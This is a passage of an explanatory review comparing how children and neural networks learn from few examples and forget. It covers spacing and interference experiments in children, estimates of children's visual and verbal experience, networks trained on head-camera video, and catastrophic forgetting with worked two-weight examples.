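Only one result suggested otherwise. After a day, four-year-olds mixed up the two places more often than six-year-olds did on the unique pairs, but not on the overlapping ones. Benear and colleagues took this as evidence that the delay protected the younger children's overlapping memories. The evidence is weak, because it is one interaction among several analyses and shows a smaller gap between age groups rather than better memory.

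The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Benear and colleagues waited one day and showed each pair once, while Darby and Sloutsky waited two days and had children practise until they knew the answers. Benear and colleagues suggest that delays help knowledge built up by repetition more than they help memory for a single event. The 48-hour result can't be treated as a general rule, however, because an older experiment by Lee and Bussey found interference over much longer gaps. As Fatania and Mercer describe it, four- and seven-year-olds learned which fruit and which room in a toy house went with various items of clothing. Two days later, some of them played the same game with different fruit. Three weeks after that, those children remembered less of the original game than children who had not played the second one. Playing the original game three times improved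 children's memory of it but did not protect that memory from interference.

Interference in childhood can therefore last, but it is usually partial. In the map experiment in *Related memories exhibit interference during learning in adults*, children were still 83% accurate on the original locations overall, compared with 92% for adults. The near-total loss occurred when the same objects changed owners within minutes and the test followed immediately.

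### Whether forgetting helps children generalise

In *Learning to Remember Words*, Vlach (2019) argues that forgetting is also useful. Suppose a child sees a brown dog in a park and a month later a white dog in a kitchen. By then, her memory of every detail of the first dog has begun to fade. Seeing the second dog reminds her of what the two have in common, such as four legs and barking, and retrieving those memories slows their later decay. She does not retrieve the park or the brown coat, so her memories of them keep fading. After several dogs, she remembers mostly the features that matter for deciding what else is a dog.

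The best evidence for this comes from spacing, which means leaving gaps between examples. In one experiment that Vlach describes, two-year-olds learned an invented name from four objects. Some children saw all four together, some saw them one right after another, and some saw them with gaps in between. The children who had gaps did worst during the lesson, and after the first gap they failed to retrieve the name. But fifteen minutes later, they were the only group that still knew it. An earlier experiment by Vlach and others found the same advantage with gaps of 30 seconds and a test three minutes after the lesson. Children can thus do better during a lesson but remember less of it later.

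The gaps have to suit the child's age. In another experiment, infants heard some names six times in a row and others six times with 26 seconds of other material between repetitions. At 16 months they learned only the names repeated without gaps, but at 20 months they learned both kinds. If a child has completely forgotten a name by the next repetition, the child has to start learning it again.

Spacing experiments cannot show that forgetting itself helps, because the children also see new examples and try to recall the name. Knabe, Schonberg and Vlach (2023), in *When time shifts the boundaries*, removed the new examples to test the effect of forgetting alone. They showed children aged three to five a single drawing of an invented creature or object and named it four times. They then showed five altered versions, with one to five features changed, and asked whether each had the same name.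 The children answered immediately for some categories and after five minutes of playing with Play-Doh for others.

The children accepted fewer of the altered versions after the break, although they should have accepted more if forgetting simply wore away irrelevant detail. In the first experiment, with 37 children, acceptance fell from 79% to 61%. In the second, with 32 children and the altered versions in random order, it fell from 74% to 62%. A third experiment tested memory for single features. At first, children were somewhat better than chance at telling which parts had belonged to the original, with about 26 of 42 answers right, but after five minutes they got about 21 right, the level expected from guessing. Knabe and colleagues suggest that a child who remembers only the triangle on a creature's chest will reject a new creature that lacks the triangle, even if everything else matches.

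Knabe and colleagues regard this narrowing as support for the idea that forgetting aids abstraction, but the data do not clearly support that reading. The altered versions had no right answer, so accepting fewer of them was not better generalisation, and the children had kept no particular set of useful features. In Vlach's account, later examples pick out the features worth keeping, but these children saw no later examples. A child who has seen one Dalmatian and then waits may become less sure what else the word covers. The procedure also allows other explanations. The delayed categories always came second, when the children may have been tired, and the children saw all six of the delayed examples before the break, so they may have confused one with another. Knabe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of time from this kind of interference.

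The evidence thus supports spaced repetition much better than it supports forgetting as a benefit in its own right.

### What children keep, and for how long

When adults teach a few words thoroughly, young children remember them for a long time. Gordon, McGregor and colleagues (2016), in *Preschool Children's Memory for Word Forms Remains Stable Over Several Days*, taught 32 children aged three to five 12 invented names for objects, six in each of two sessions a week apart. They named the objects directly, spaced the repetitions and let the children handle the objects. To test the children, the experimenter held up a toy and offered three names, such as "dorb", "vorb" and "zinnip", and the child pointed to a dot that stood for one of them. The children did about as well two or three days later as they had after ten minutes. Some took the test again after six months to a year, without further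 lessons from the researchers. They still did better than chance, though worse than before, and scores were lower after longer waits.

Infants can also remember simple things for weeks if they have practised them. In experiments that Wojcik reviews, babies learned that kicking made a mobile over the crib move, and older infants learned that pressing a button made a toy train run. Two-month-olds remembered for a day, three-month-olds for a week and six-month-olds for two weeks. Twelve-month-olds remembered for about eight weeks, and 18-month-olds for about 13. These experiments tested memory for an action and its effect, so they do not show that a baby could remember a word for as long, but they make it unlikely that young children's memories are fragile in general.

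A word that a child hears once in a measuring game is the least favourable case for retention, and the names of common animals are close to the most favourable. A child may hear "dog" every week for years, from different people and about different dogs, and sometimes say it herself. This gives her the repetition, gaps and retrieval practice that helped in the laboratory. None of these experiments followed an ordinary word through months of such use, so it remains an inference that the same causes explain why children seldom lose such words. The comparison with networks is also uneven, because a child who still knows what a horse is after learning "zebra" has usually kept seeing horses, in fields or picture books, while the network that trained on zebras alone has not.

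## Measurements of the experience behind few-example learning

By the age of five, a child has been awake for more than 20,000 hours. To compare this experience with a network's pretraining, researchers have estimated how many images a child has seen, trained networks on video from cameras that children wore on their heads, and counted the words children hear.

### Children and networks on distorted photographs

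Networks trained on about a million photographs recognise clear pictures about as well as adults but do poorly when the pictures are noisy or smeared. Networks trained on far more photographs recognise these damaged pictures about as well as people do. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) asked whether people, too, owe this ability to the number of images they have seen. If so, it should be weak in young children and grow with age.

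The study tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each photograph appeared for 0.3 seconds, followed by random noise, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a knife, a bear or a clock. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. One group saw pictures in which up to 35% of the pixels had turned black or white, and the experimenters told them that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. A second group saw smeared pictures. A third saw some pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

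Accuracy rose with age, most sharply between the groups aged 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. But the distortions lowered the youngest children's scores by nearly the same proportion as the adults' scores, and these children did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on 1.3 million photographs. The youngest children scored lower than adults largely because of a few categories. They recognised airplanes almost as well as adults did, but they recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%.

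Children also resembled adults in how they recognised things. When a picture's shape and surface matched different objects, the youngest group went by shape in 88% of the answers that matched either one, and adults in 97%. The five networks did so in 8% to 57%. Children and adults tended to fail on the same distorted pictures, while networks and people mostly failed on different ones. Huber and colleagues conclude that people and networks achieve the same robustness in different ways.

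Part of that difference may come from the kind of images rather than their number. Lu (2025) trained ordinary networks on pictures whose sharpness, colour and contrast changed gradually to imitate the development of human sight from birth to age 25. The networks came close to the human preference for shape and were less affected by damage to the pictures.

### Counting the images a child has seen

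In a 2022 preprint, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann compared amounts of experience by counting fixations, the brief pauses between eye movements in which people take in most visual information. They calculated that by an average age of 5.1 years, a child has been awake for 99.4 million seconds and, at 2.56 fixations per second, has made 254 million fixations. The waking time looks somewhat high, at nearly 15 hours a day.

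A child who stares at a spoon for ten seconds does not see 25 new images, so Huber and colleagues also divided the total by 3, 24 and 60. The table adds two rows that divide waking time directly.

| What counts as a new image | Images by about age five |
|---|---|
| Every fixation | 254 million |
| One fixation in 3 (about one image a second) | 85 million |
| One image every two seconds | 50 million |
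| One fixation in 24 (about one image every nine seconds) | 11 million |
| One fixation in 60 (about one image every 23 seconds) | 4 million |
| One image a minute | 1.7 million |

Huber and colleagues describe their lowest estimate as one image a minute, but dividing fixations by 60 gives one image about every 23 seconds. Their highest estimate is 60 times their lowest, even without that correction.

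Counting a network's images is ambiguous too, because training usually goes through the same photographs many times.

| Network | Different photographs | Total presentations | Accuracy on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million | Below 4- to 6-year-olds |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million | Below 4- to 6-year-olds |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million | Like a six- or seven-year-old |
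| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million | Similar to BiT-M |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion | Like a 13- to 15-year-old |

Children do not need billions of images, since even a teenager has made only about 780 million fixations. Whether they need fewer than BiT-M depends on how images are counted. BiT-M's 420 million presentations exceed every estimate for a five-year-old, but they came from only 14 million different photographs. At one image every nine seconds, a five-year-old has seen fewer than 14 million images and an eight-year-old has seen more. If every fixation counts as an image, the five-year-old has seen 18 times that number. Huber and colleagues accept that BiT-M is an exception to their pattern when they count only different photographs.

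Head-camera recordings suggest that toddlers very often see the same few objects, such as one cup or one chair, whereas a photograph collection contains many different cups and chairs. Nobody knows whether this repetition helps or hinders children's learning.

### Networks trained on a child's own recordings

Training a network on video of what a child saw avoids the problem of counting the child's experiences. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, did this with recordings from three young children. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, then trained more capable networks on the same kind of recordings. They used 194 hours from one child, aged 6 to 30 months, and about 140 hours from each of the other two. The networks received no labels. One of the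 methods trained a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same frame.

Orhan and Lake tested each network by freezing it and training one simple layer on top with labelled pictures. Across nine tasks, the network trained on the first child's video scored 70% as well as the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.28 million photographs. An untrained network scored 19%. The networks trained on the other two children's video came within about five points of the first. They did less well at separating an object from its background. When a similar network had to fill in the missing half of a picture, it got colours and rough outlines right but not details such as a dog's legs.

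The video totals about 40 days of a child's waking life. Orhan and Lake think more video would help, and estimate that a realistic amount would be roughly 100 times larger. Their results suggest that a strong built-in bias toward objects or kinds of object is less necessary, but the 30% shortfall means one could still be needed.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on words as well as video. They used 61 hours of the first child's video, recorded from 6 to 25 months of age and covering about 1% of the child's waking time, with 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network represented frames and another represented utterances. Training made the representations of a frame and an utterance more alike if they had occurred together and less alike if they had not.

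In a test like those psychologists give toddlers, the network had to pick which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball", so guessing would score 25%. On frames from the same child's recordings, covering 22 concepts, the network scored 61.6%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the training pairs, so that words no longer went with the scenes in which the child had heard them, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 66.7%. On 64 kinds of object photographed against white backgrounds, however, the child-trained network scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. The child-trained network had therefore learned the words mostly for the child's own surroundings, and could rarely extend them to unfamiliar examples, as a toddler does when calling an unfamiliar dog "dog".

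The network's task was also easier than a child's in some ways, because it was trained on transcripts, which mark where each word begins and ends, and on the same recordings repeatedly. It was harder in other ways, because the network received single frames rather than events and could not point, reach or ask questions.

A larger study had more discouraging results. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of video from many children and tested them on words and grammar. The networks scored 53.6% and 50.5% where guessing gives 50%, while CLIP scored 78.8%. Networks trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs scored 66.5% and 61.9%, so the size of the training set was not the only obstacle. Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the loose connection between what adults say and what the camera shows, since adults also talk about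 things out of view, such as lunch or a ball that has rolled away. When the researchers gave every photograph the wrong caption, scores fell to chance. But with three quarters of the captions wrong, one kind of network still scored 61%, so it could tolerate many mismatches.

This conflicts with Vong and colleagues less than it seems to, because Lin and colleagues tested their networks on new pictures rather than on frames from the children's own recordings. In both studies, networks did poorly at applying the learned words to new pictures. Lin and colleagues suggest that a better learner would follow a conversation over time and use cues such as gaze and pointing.

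A head camera also does not record where the child is looking. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, used recordings from 38 toddlers, aged 12 to 24 months, who wore eye trackers while playing with 24 toys for about 15 minutes. They trained networks on the small part of each frame around the toddler's gaze to give similar representations to moments close together in time. A simple classifier on top of the network named the toys with 86.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 83.8% with the centre of each frame, 78.4% with a wide view around the centre, and 73.6% with a randomly chosen spot.

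Using the true gaze instead of the centre of the frame added only 2.5 points, since toddlers tend to have what interests them in front of them. The larger gain came from leaving out the surroundings. Toddlers also looked longer than their caregivers at toys they were holding, and networks trained on toddlers' views did somewhat better than those trained on adults' views. The test covered only the 24 toys in the recordings, so it measured recognition of familiar objects, not extension to new ones.

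The best result so far from children's video concerns visual perception rather than names or categories. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the rest of a video frame from a tenth of it and a full frame recorded a fraction of a second earlier. Doing this well required detecting what had moved. The researchers could then shift a small patch of an object in the input and find the object's outline from what else the network predicted would move. After training on 868 hours of video, the network came close to specialised systems trained with human labels at following motion, judging depth and outlining objects. It did about as well when trained on 132 hours from one child.

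The network also did about as well after seeing that child's clips only once, in order of age, with shuffling only within periods of five minutes to a day. This result is relevant to retention because a child's experience also comes in order and only once, and here the order did not cause severe forgetting. However, motion, depth and objects probably recur constantly in the child's days, so the network never went long without practice at any of them.

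Other networks usually train on the same recordings many times, so hours of video can be a poor guide to the amount of training. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compares two video models of similar size and reports 2.7 million clip presentations for the one trained on up to 868 hours of video, and about 405 million for the one trained on 472 hours.

### Words heard and words read

Vong and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the age of five. A model trained on a trillion words has had about 29,000 to 100,000 times as many. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank puts the difference at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. His possible explanations for how children learn from so much less language include the concepts they have before they learn the words, what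 they see and touch, and their conversations with other people.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can do when trained on roughly as many words as a child encounters. Its two main tracks limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). On the organisers' tests, the winning entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words (Warstadt et al., *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2023). Large models therefore do not need all their text to learn the skills those tests measure, many of which concern grammar.

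In 2025 the BabyLM organisers ranked scores on language tasks separately from similarity to human behaviour. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the model that won on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learns by filling in hidden words, and the way it hides them changes during training. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the fourth round.

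The comparison with children is loose despite the word limits. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia. Entrants may also use unlimited computing power and go through the text ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. On the other hand, the text leaves out everything the child sees and does while hearing them.

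### How a pretrained network learns from a few examples

Like the Omniglot network, a pretrained network can learn a new category while its weights stay fixed. It represents each picture as a list of numbers. Suppose each list has only two numbers. Two zebra pictures give (8, 2) and (6, 4), and their average, (7, 3), is the zebra prototype. Two horse pictures give (2, 3) and (4, 5), with a prototype of (3, 4). A new picture that gives (6, 2) is much closer to the zebra prototype, so the network classifies it as a zebra.

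Calculating an average takes almost no learning. Everything depends on whether pretraining has put zebras in one region and horses in another. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out when this succeeds. They treat the pictures of each category as a cloud of points. For two clouds of the same size, a simplified version of their result is:

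$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{d^2/2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD} + d^2 q\left(1+\dfrac{1}{m}\right)}}$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, $m$ is the number of examples of each category, and $d$ is the distance between the centres of the clouds, in cloud radii. $D$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the pictures of a category vary, and $q$ is the share of that variation along the line between the two centres. An SNR of 0 means 50% correct, 1 means 84% and 2 means 98%.

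The table sets $d^2$ at 0.2, so the clouds overlap heavily in the sense that their centres are less than half a radius apart.

| Directions of variation ($D$) | Share along the line ($q$) | One example | Five examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62% | 76% | 100% |
| 50 | 0 | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 69% | 79% | 84% |

Having more directions of variation helps. Every zebra is untypical in some way, so a prototype based on a single zebra is off-centre. But if zebras can differ in 50 ways rather than 10, the next zebra is less likely to be untypical in the same way, and the error in the prototype matters less. The last row shows a limit that more examples cannot remove. If zebras vary in the same respect that separates them from horses, some will always be mistaken for horses.

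Sorscher and colleagues found that the theory fits both trained networks and recordings from macaque visual cortex. It also helps explain two results described earlier. When Vinyals and colleagues removed all dogs from the training set, the remaining images did little to push their classifier toward representations that separate dog breeds. In Vong and colleagues' network, frames of "hand" and "toy" were widely scattered around their average, and the network did poorly on those words, while frames of "car" and "crib" formed tight clusters.

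On this account, few-example learning needs good representations and a place to store the prototype, but no special fast way of changing the network. Adding a zebra prototype to a stored list also leaves the horse prototype unchanged. Whether children do anything like this is unknown.

### Evolution as pretraining

If early experience cannot account for a child's abilities, the rest may come from evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to shape animal brains. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2021), in *A Four-Year-Old Can Outperform ResNet-50*, suggested that children may not need billions of images because evolution has already optimised how they represent and process what they see. Their 2023 article treats evolution as one of several possible sources, along with richer data and replay, in which the brain reactivates stored experiences and learns from them again.

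Comparing evolution with pretraining can mislead, because pretraining stores what it learns in the weights, while evolution has to pass everything through the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The 928 million weights of BiT-M take up about five times as much space at the usual precision, and a human brain has many trillions of connections. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection, but they could specify the overall wiring, the rules by which connections change and some preferences, such as an interest in faces or moving things.

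Aw and colleagues propose a division of this kind, in which evolution could supply the network's design, its learning rule and the procedures for reading motion or depth out of it, and experience would supply the content. Their experiments show that design can matter a lot, since networks that trained on the same children's video but had to fill in gaps spread equally over both frames did substantially worse.

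That is evidence of what a small amount of built-in structure could do, not of what babies have. A fair comparison would therefore also include the decades engineers spent trying and discarding network designs, since that search did for networks some of what evolution did for brains. The theory that evolution rather than experience explains children's abilities is hard to test on four-year-olds, who have had years of experience. Huber and colleagues see a need for data on infants, who were too young for their pointing task.

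### What recordings cannot settle

The recordings cover a small and perhaps unusual part of childhood. The three children in the video Orhan and Lake used wore the camera for one or two hours a week, starting at six to eight months, when most infants can already tell many objects apart. Parents may also have chosen convenient hours, and recordings of quiet mornings at home don't reliably show how often a child sees dogs.

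A network's success on the recordings shows that they contain information some learner can use, but not that children use it in the same way. Orhan and Lake point out that the standard training procedure is biologically implausible and may extract more than a brain could, in which case children would need more built-in help than the networks did. The recordings also reflect the child's choices about what to pick up and look at, so a network trained on them benefits from those choices without making them itself.

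A network's failure is just as hard to interpret. The near-chance scores in Lin and colleagues' study could mean that children rely on inborn knowledge of what people tend to talk about. They could equally mean that children use gaze, touch and the flow of conversation, which the networks did not receive, or that the training method was poor. Aw and colleagues got much better results from nearly the same footage by changing the method, but their results were for vision rather than words.

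## Experiments on forgetting in networks trained on one task after another

The network that saw one child's video clips in order did not forget severely, probably because motion and depth appear in every clip. To study forgetting, researchers remove that repetition by training a network on one task, then only on another, and testing it again on the first. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the first demonstration of severe forgetting in 1989, using a small network that learned sums.

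### The ones and the twos

McCloskey and Cohen trained their network on the 17 "ones" facts, such as 1 + 4 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), reports that the network's score on the ones dropped from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos. The score was 1% after five more rounds and zero by the fifteenth. A popular essay, *How should a brain learn?*, adds that the network was by then answering ones problems as if they were twos problems, so its answer to 4 + 1 would be close to 6.

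Researchers already knew that new training would disturb a network's old answers, because the same weights produce both, but they had not expected the disturbance to be this severe. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and others suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

People in comparable experiments forget less abruptly. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn a new adjective for each syllable. The volunteers lost the original pairs gradually as they practised the new ones. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task modelled more closely on this experiment, and its recall of the old answers again collapsed. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same kind of loss in networks of various sizes and types.

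### Why the old answer goes

A single unit with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the unit has to score how horse-like an animal is, using two facts about it: $x_1$ is 1 if the animal has a mane, and $x_2$ is 1 if it has a plain coat. The score is

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

A horse has a mane and a plain coat, so its input is (1, 1), and it should score 1. A zebra has a mane but no plain coat, so its input is (1, 0), and it should score 0. Both weights start at zero, and each row of the table shows the result of training on one animal until its score is right.

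| Training | $w_1$ (mane) | $w_2$ (plain coat) | Horse's score | Zebra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then zebra | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then horse | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Then zebra | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Many more turns of each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on the horse raises both weights equally, because both features are present and the example gives no information about which one matters. Training on the zebra can only change $w_1$, since the zebra's second input is zero. It brings $w_1$ down to 0, which is right for the zebra but halves the horse's score. If training keeps alternating between the two animals, this forgetting halves each time, and the weights approach (0, 1), which suits both. Those weights would have worked from the start, but training on one animal at a time corrects only that animal's error.

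The loss comes from the input that the two animals share. Training on a trout, described by a third input for fins, would change only a third weight, so the horse's score would stay the same. But sharing also allows a crude form of generalisation. After training on the horse alone, the unit gives a score of at least 0.5 to any animal with a mane, including animals it was not trained on. French traces catastrophic forgetting to the same shared weights that let networks generalise. Several early remedies reduced the overlap by letting only a few units respond to each input. The networks forgot less, but they also generalised less well to new examples and were worse at telling inputs apart.

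Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derive a general rule for simple networks of this kind. For one unit and one new example, with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, it comes down to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - (w_{\text{old}} \cdot u)\,u + \frac{y}{|x|}\,u, \qquad u = \frac{x}{|x|}$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of the input and $u$ is its direction. The middle term removes the old weights' component along $u$, the last term puts the new answer in its place, and the component at right angles to $u$ stays the same. The zebra's direction is (1, 0), so training on it erases the old value of $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged.

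Each new task overwrites part of what a network learned before, so the order of the tasks affects how much it retains. In Li and Hiratani's example, a network learned to tell cats from ships, then frogs from trucks, then horses from deer. Its final average score was higher when it learned these tasks in reverse order. Their analysis suggests starting with the least typical task, ending with the most typical, and putting dissimilar tasks next to each other. Following these rules improved the results of two kinds of network on three standard image collections. The rules require knowing all the tasks in advance, which may be possible in a school but not in a toddler's everyday surroundings.

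### Three ways to set the test

How much a network appears to forget depends heavily on how it is tested. Researchers often train a network on handwritten digits, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 9. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings by whether the network is told the task, here which pair of digits a picture comes from, and, if not, whether it has to infer it.

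| Setting | Is the task known at the test? | The question, for digits | An everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | This is a 0 or a 1. Which is it? | Learning the piano, then the violin |
| Domain-incremental | No, and the network need not work it out | Is this digit even or odd? | Driving in sunshine, then in snow |
| Class-incremental | No, and the network must work it out | Which of the ten digits is this? | Learning to name more and more objects |

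Forgetting is easy to prevent when the task is known. Each task can have its own output layer or even its own network, and *Three types of incremental learning* points out that with separate networks there is no forgetting at all. The difficulty is to do better than separate networks by using what is learned in one task to help with another.

Even a single shared network is more accurate when it is told the task. Suppose it sees a handwritten 0 after training on 2 and 3, and its scores are 0.3 for "0", 0.1 for "1" and 0.9 for "3". With the same weights, it is right if it only has to choose between 0 and 1, but wrong if it has to choose among all ten digits. This second test, called class-incremental, is harder partly because the network has to distinguish digits that never appeared together in training, such as 0 and 3. Methods that protect important weights often work in the two easier settings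 but fail in the class-incremental one.

A child naming animals in a picture book faces the class-incremental version, since nobody tells her when she learned each animal. Some experiments on people, however, have included a cue to the task. In Darby and Sloutsky's first experiment, adults seem to have used the background colour as such a cue, while preschoolers did not. Some of the difference between adults and children in that experiment may therefore come from whether they noticed which task they faced. A network's score on a task-incremental test, where it is told which task it faces, is a poor match for the children's scores.

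### How much the network has really lost

A network that gives no right answers on an old task may still have kept much of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, extended McCloskey and Cohen's simulations with a measure from Ebbinghaus, who estimated how much of a forgotten list remained by comparing the time needed to relearn it with the time first needed to learn it. The networks could often relearn very quickly material that they seemed to have lost completely. In the two-weight example, a unit that has gone from horse to zebra has half as far to go to recover the horse as a unit starting from zero. French cautions that later work found cases in which networks lost more and did not relearn quickly.

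The same measure allows a comparison with animals. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, so they showed no sign of remembering the first lesson. Other rats learned both intervals in the same period, with food coming sometimes at 8 seconds and sometimes at 40, and could later switch quickly between them. French thinks a simple network would behave in almost exactly the same way. Severe interference therefore also occurs in animals, at least when a new lesson directly contradicts an old one.

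More recently, researchers have tested whether a network still holds information about an old task. They use the kind of test that Orhan and Lake used, freezing the network and training one simple layer on top of it, here with labelled examples of the old task. If this layer does well, the network still held the information needed for the task. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen reports that inner layers often preserve this information when performance has dropped, and that interference is strongest at the last layers, which turn representations into answers. Retraining those layers can then restore performance on the old task fairly easily.

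Layers that respond to edges and shapes help with almost any picture, so the simple layer might do well on horses even if the network had never trained on them. The result shows memory of the old task only if the layer does better than it would with such a network. The test also reuses old examples, so it shows that a loss is easy to repair, but the network still fails at the old task until then.

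### Size and pretraining

McCloskey and Cohen's network was tiny and started from random weights, and both affect how much a network forgets. In 1993 McRae and Hetherington trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular subject before teaching it anything else, and found that later learning no longer caused interference. French's intuitive explanation is that such a sample captures the subject's regularities, so new examples look much like old ones. In the two-weight example, a unit that starts with the weights (0, 1) already gives zebras a score of 0, so training it on zebras doesn't change its weights or its score for the horse.

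Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that the same holds for modern image networks. Large pretrained networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and the advantage grew with the size of the network and of its pretraining data. Lampinen describes the effect in language models too, and explains that width, the number of units in each layer, should help because each task changes a smaller share of the weights in a wider network, and the changes for different tasks are closer to being at right angles to each other. In Li and Hiratani's formula, a new task does no damage when its inputs are at right angles to the old inputs.

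Pretraining should help less when the new material contradicts the old, because no regularity can fit both. If the cap that belonged to Mickey Mouse now belongs to Winnie the Pooh, even a very large network must change some answer unless the input shows which game is being played.

Making networks larger has not eliminated forgetting either. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) cites a 2025 finding that performance on old tasks drops briefly even in large language models. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found some forgetting in every kind of deep learning it tested, including training on data that never changed. It defines forgetting more broadly than a loss of accuracy on old tasks, as a loss of consistency in a network's predictions from one update to the next. By that definition, every ordinary training step causes some forgetting.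 For example, a step on zebras undoes a little of what the network has just learned about horses. In the experiments, a moderate amount of this forgetting made learning more efficient.

That result differs from Vlach's suggestion that children benefit from forgetting. She describes details that fade with time, whereas the network forgets because training on new examples changes its weights. The network could not learn from those examples without such changes.

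### Losing the ability to learn

Remedies for forgetting usually work by limiting how much a network's weights change, but a network whose weights cannot change cannot learn. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma. Average scores across tasks can hide the conflict. In an example from van de Ven and colleagues, a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and never learns the new one.

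Even without a remedy for forgetting, networks can become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a network to tell two categories of photographs apart, then two others, and so on for 2,000 pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no inner layers.

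Part of the explanation is that some units get stuck at an output of zero. In many networks, a unit's final step turns any negative sum into zero. If the weights drift so far that a unit's sum is negative for every input, its output is always zero, and a slight change to its weights does not affect the error. The steepness $\partial L / \partial w$ in the training formula is then zero, so the unit's weights stop changing. A network that trains long enough on changing tasks can accumulate many such units. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small share of little-used units to new random values.

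Lampinen writes that other common techniques also help, including weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and layer normalisation, which keeps the activity of each layer within a standard range. Lampinen also notes an argument that the problem is partly an artefact of experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, since a network might keep its plasticity if its surroundings changed gradually, as a child's mostly do.

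Earlier learning can also make later learning faster. The toddlers who learned a few categories organised by shape then learned ordinary nouns more quickly, and the pretrained networks in the previous section needed only a few examples of a new category. In both cases, the early lessons taught something that the later ones could use. Dohare and colleagues' photograph tasks also had much in common, since all of them required recognising objects. The decline therefore cannot come simply from the tasks being unrelated, and seems to have more to do with what long training does to the units.

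### The stability gap

For years, most researchers tested old tasks only after a network had finished learning each new one. In 2023, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars reported results from testing throughout training. Their networks practised examples of the old tasks while learning a new one, a form of replay that normally prevents most forgetting. Accuracy on the old task still fell sharply at each switch, then partly or fully recovered. The usual testing schedule had missed this temporary drop, which researchers call the stability gap.

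Van de Ven (2026), in *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, shows that the drop occurs even when the network trains on all the old data along with the new, so too little practice on old examples cannot fully explain it.

The two-weight unit behaves the same way. Suppose it has learned the horse, so its weights are (0.5, 0.5), and then trains on the horse and the zebra together at every step. The error $L$ is half the sum of the two squared mistakes, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1.

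| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Horse's score (should be 1) | Zebra's score (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

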